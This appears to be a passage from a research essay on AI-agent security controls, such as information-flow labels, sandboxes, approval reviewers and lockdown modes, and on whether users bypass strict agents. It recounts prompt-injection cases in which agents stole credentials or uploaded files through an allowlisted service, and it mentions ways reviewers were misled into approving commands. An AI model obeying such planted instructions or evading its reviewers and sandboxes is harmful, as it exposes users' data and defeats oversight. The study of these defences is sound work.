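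The figures show that many developers silence frequent prompts about routine commands. Constrained agents prompt less often, and someone who silences fifty routine prompts a day might still read an occasional one about private data going to a stranger. The older research on security warnings is only an analogy, since ignoring a warning does not disable the control behind it.

### Models as approvers

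Replacing a careless person with a model may improve security even though it weakens the formal guarantee. In an Anthropic study, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

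OpenAI's reviewer rarely interrupts users. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by agents that OpenAI's own staff used, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and servers the agent can reach. The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and in four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue. But Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

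### Rules that allow too much

Many users also write standing rules that allow more than they may realise. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

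Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users. One person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the copy's protections turned off.

This is good evidence that people loosen permissions on commands, but nobody has measured how often they loosen labels. A developer whose agent keeps refusing to act on email could stop the refusals by marking the mailbox as trusted. Software can prevent some of this loosening. For example, Claude Code ignores very broad rules while auto mode is on, because those rules would let commands skip the reviewer.

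### Untrusted text in the user's request

If an agent refuses to do what an email asks, the user can copy the email into the request. No study reports how often people do this. The nearest evidence is an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a prepared prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats.

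The employee was not trying to avoid a refusal, and one person cannot show how common the behaviour is. In the exercise, the attacker's text arrived as the user's own words, so the looser FIDES rule for messages would have treated the request as trusted and allowed the theft. A separate confidentiality rule could have stopped it if the credentials carried a label restricting who could read them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as keeping the credentials out of its reach and blocking unapproved outgoing traffic.

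### Unapproved tools at work

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned AI agents for work. This is limited evidence that people leave approved tools, because the figure comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders in July and August 2025, not from logs or from employees themselves. It also does not show why employees used these agents. Only 47% of organisations said they were implementing specific security controls for generative AI, so some employees may have had no constrained agent to avoid.

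Developers, at least, could easily switch to another agent. Of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 91.1% used at least two coding agents and 73.8% at least three. But users don't always take a refused task to another agent. In the same survey, 59% said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves was faster or easier, and 38% said they did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Someone who does a refused task by hand loses time but avoids the risk of a prompt injection taking control of an agent.

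### What a study would need to measure

No published study appears to follow people who use an agent with information-flow control. A useful study would record each time the agent refused a legitimate request and whether the user then approved the action, changed a label, pasted text into the request, opened another tool, did the work by hand or gave up. The agent's logs would omit much of this, so researchers would also need records from the user's other tools.

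Researchers would need to randomly assign people to a strict or a looser agent and send harmless simulated attacks to both groups for several weeks. They should count successful attacks across all of each person's work, including work done in other tools. If they counted only attacks on the assigned agent, the strict agent would look safer each time someone stopped using it.

### FIDES as Microsoft ships it

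Such a study may have to wait, because available products with information-flow control are mostly experimental and developers have to turn them on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES works only in Python so far. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a new FIDES option from 13 November that Microsoft still calls experimental.

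A developer adds FIDES by attaching a configuration object called `SecureAgentConfig`. Microsoft's documentation gives these defaults once it is attached:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `enable_policy_enforcement` | On | Checks tool calls against the policies |
| `block_on_violation` | On | Refuses calls that break a policy |
| `approval_on_violation` | Off | If on, asks a person instead of refusing |
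| `auto_hide_untrusted` | On | Shows the planner a variable name in place of untrusted content |
| `default_integrity` | Untrusted | Labels tool results that have no integrity label |
| `default_confidentiality` | Public | Labels tool results that have no confidentiality label |
| `enable_audit_log` | On | Records calls that FIDES blocks or sends for approval |

A developer can turn FIDES off by removing the configuration or setting `enable_policy_enforcement` to false. If it is set to false, the software still tracks labels but blocks nothing. Microsoft suggests using this setting to see what the policies would block before enforcing them. The user of the finished agent can override a refusal only if the developer has turned on approvals. The approval request shows the tool and the label that caused the problem, and Microsoft acknowledges that it contains little other explanation.

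The default for unlabelled data has changed. According to the May announcement, FIDES would treat a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label it. According to the current documentation, it treats that output as untrusted and public, which fixes the weakness that Narisetty and colleagues reported. The new default is secure only for integrity, although Microsoft calls it secure without that qualification. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, FIDES will treat salaries as public, and the confidentiality policy will not stop the agent from posting them.

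The documentation is also inconsistent about tools without a stated policy. It says developers must list the tools that may run after the agent has read untrusted data, but in its main example, an unlisted file-reading tool runs anyway. Developers who rely on the default should test it.

### Information-flow control on GitHub

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for this technique in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Users have to turn it on with a setting, and it enforces policies for only some of the tools that connect the agent to GitHub. GitHub's tool server can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted.

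These labels let the agent work without interruption if it uses only public or only private repositories. They also carry some risk, because an outsider's text becomes trusted if a colleague copies it into a private repository. In Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel, the system asks the user instead of refusing when a message from an untrusted context would reach unauthorised readers. The prompts and users' answers to them would therefore matter a great deal in practice.

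GitHub also offers a filter for its automated workflows. Developers set a minimum integrity level, and according to GitHub's documentation, the software removes anything below it before the model sees it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends that code-review agents see only material the project has already merged. An agent that sorts incoming reports could not work at that level, so the recommendation for it is to accept material from regular contributors but not from first-time accounts. Anyone who reads the configuration can see how far the developer has relaxed the rule.

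### Sandboxes and restricted modes

Most other products restrict what an agent can reach but do not track where its data came from. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and usually keeps the agent inside the current workspace, and a separate policy sets when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's documentation describes one option that stops the prompts but keeps the sandbox, and another that removes both. A user who is only tired of prompts can therefore keep the sandbox, but does not have to.

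The code editor Zed also sandboxes its agent's terminal and web requests by default. When the agent needs more access, Zed shows the user the privileges requested and the reason. The agent cannot request write access to the project's `.git` folder, because files there could cause commands to run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code offers a sandbox that blocks network access and prevents writing outside the workspace. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default, which relies on a model's judgement. Administrators can set a different default for their organisation or disable auto mode.

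ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is closer to the approach of withdrawing risky tools. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says the mode disables certain tools deterministically and most users do not need it. It limits ChatGPT to browsing stored copies of web pages and blocks agent mode and deep research. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. In employer-run workspaces, administrators assign it to particular members, and no other role can restore the access it removes. It does not affect Codex, so someone in Lockdown Mode may be able to do the work there with network access.

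Limits on where an agent can send data can miss leaks that labels might catch. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved sites, including Anthropic's own service. In one reported attack, planted instructions made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The software allowed the upload because the service was on the approved list. Anthropic has since blocked requests that use credentials other than the user's.

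### Why users might keep the constraints

Constraints can save users effort. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions confined to the sandbox. Prudentia's lower number of approvals suggests that information-flow control can also reduce interruptions. Even users who don't care about security might prefer a constrained agent to one that asks before every consequential action.

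Employers can also prevent people from switching the constraints off. Anthropic argues that office workers cannot be expected to judge shell commands, so administrators should set fixed boundaries for them. Such limits can lead people to look for safer workarounds. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose company considered skipping permissions too dangerous, so he or she built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a person for review. The engineer later replaced it with auto mode, but still reviews each action when the work affects other teams. Employers have less control over personal accounts on employees' own devices, and a strict rule at work gives people a reason to use those accounts.

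Some users do want limits on their agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% said they restricted their agents' access. More than half of the responses about what would make them give agents more autonomy mentioned making agents bounded, observable or reversible. But developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards, so their stated preferences may not predict what they do.

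### When a strict agent does more harm

A simple calculation shows how much avoidance it would take for a strict agent to do worse than a looser one. Let r_s, r_l and r_u be the chances that an attack succeeds against a strict agent, a looser agent and an unprotected one. Let *d* be the share of tasks that people move from the strict agent to the unprotected one, and *e* the share they move from the looser agent. The strict agent leads to more successful attacks if:

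(1 − d) × r_s + d × r_u > (1 − e) × r_l + e × r_u

If the strict agent stops every attack and nobody leaves the looser one, this becomes:

d > r_l / r_u

The evaluation of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 supplies example figures. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a threshold of 31%. Other assumptions change it considerably:

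| Assumption | Share of tasks that must move before the strict agent does worse |
|---|---|
| The strict agent stops every attack and nobody leaves the looser agent | 31% |
| People also move 10% of tasks away from the looser agent | 38% |
| 1% of attacks on the strict agent succeed | 27% |
| Attacks on the moved tasks succeed twice as often as average | 15% |

The 15% case may be the most realistic, because a strict agent tends to refuse tasks in which untrusted text influences the next action. All four rows assume that attackers attack each agent equally often and that each success does equal harm. An unapproved tool might have less access to company data, which would reduce the harm, or keep no logs, which would make an attack harder to discover. The calculation also leaves out the value of work that nobody completes.

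With GPT-5, enforcing the rules reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that FIDES completed by about 22 percentage points. If people moved all of the lost tasks to an unprotected agent, the strict agent would still do better under the 31% threshold but worse under the 15% one. Prudentia's share fell by only about 7 points, which is below every threshold in the table. Some people would do refused tasks by hand, which would lower the share that moves. Others might abandon the strict agent after a few refusals and also move the tasks it could have done safely.

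The result also depends on the model and the attacks. In the same evaluation, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models even without auto mode. At that rate, a strict agent could hardly improve on the looser one, and even moving all the work to an unprotected agent would add little risk. But the evaluation used only fixed attacks. If adaptive attacks succeeded against the looser agent 60% of the time, the low end of Rehberger's results against auto mode over a few tries, people would have to move at least 60% of their tasks to an unprotected agent before a strict agent that stopped every attack left them worse off than the looser one.
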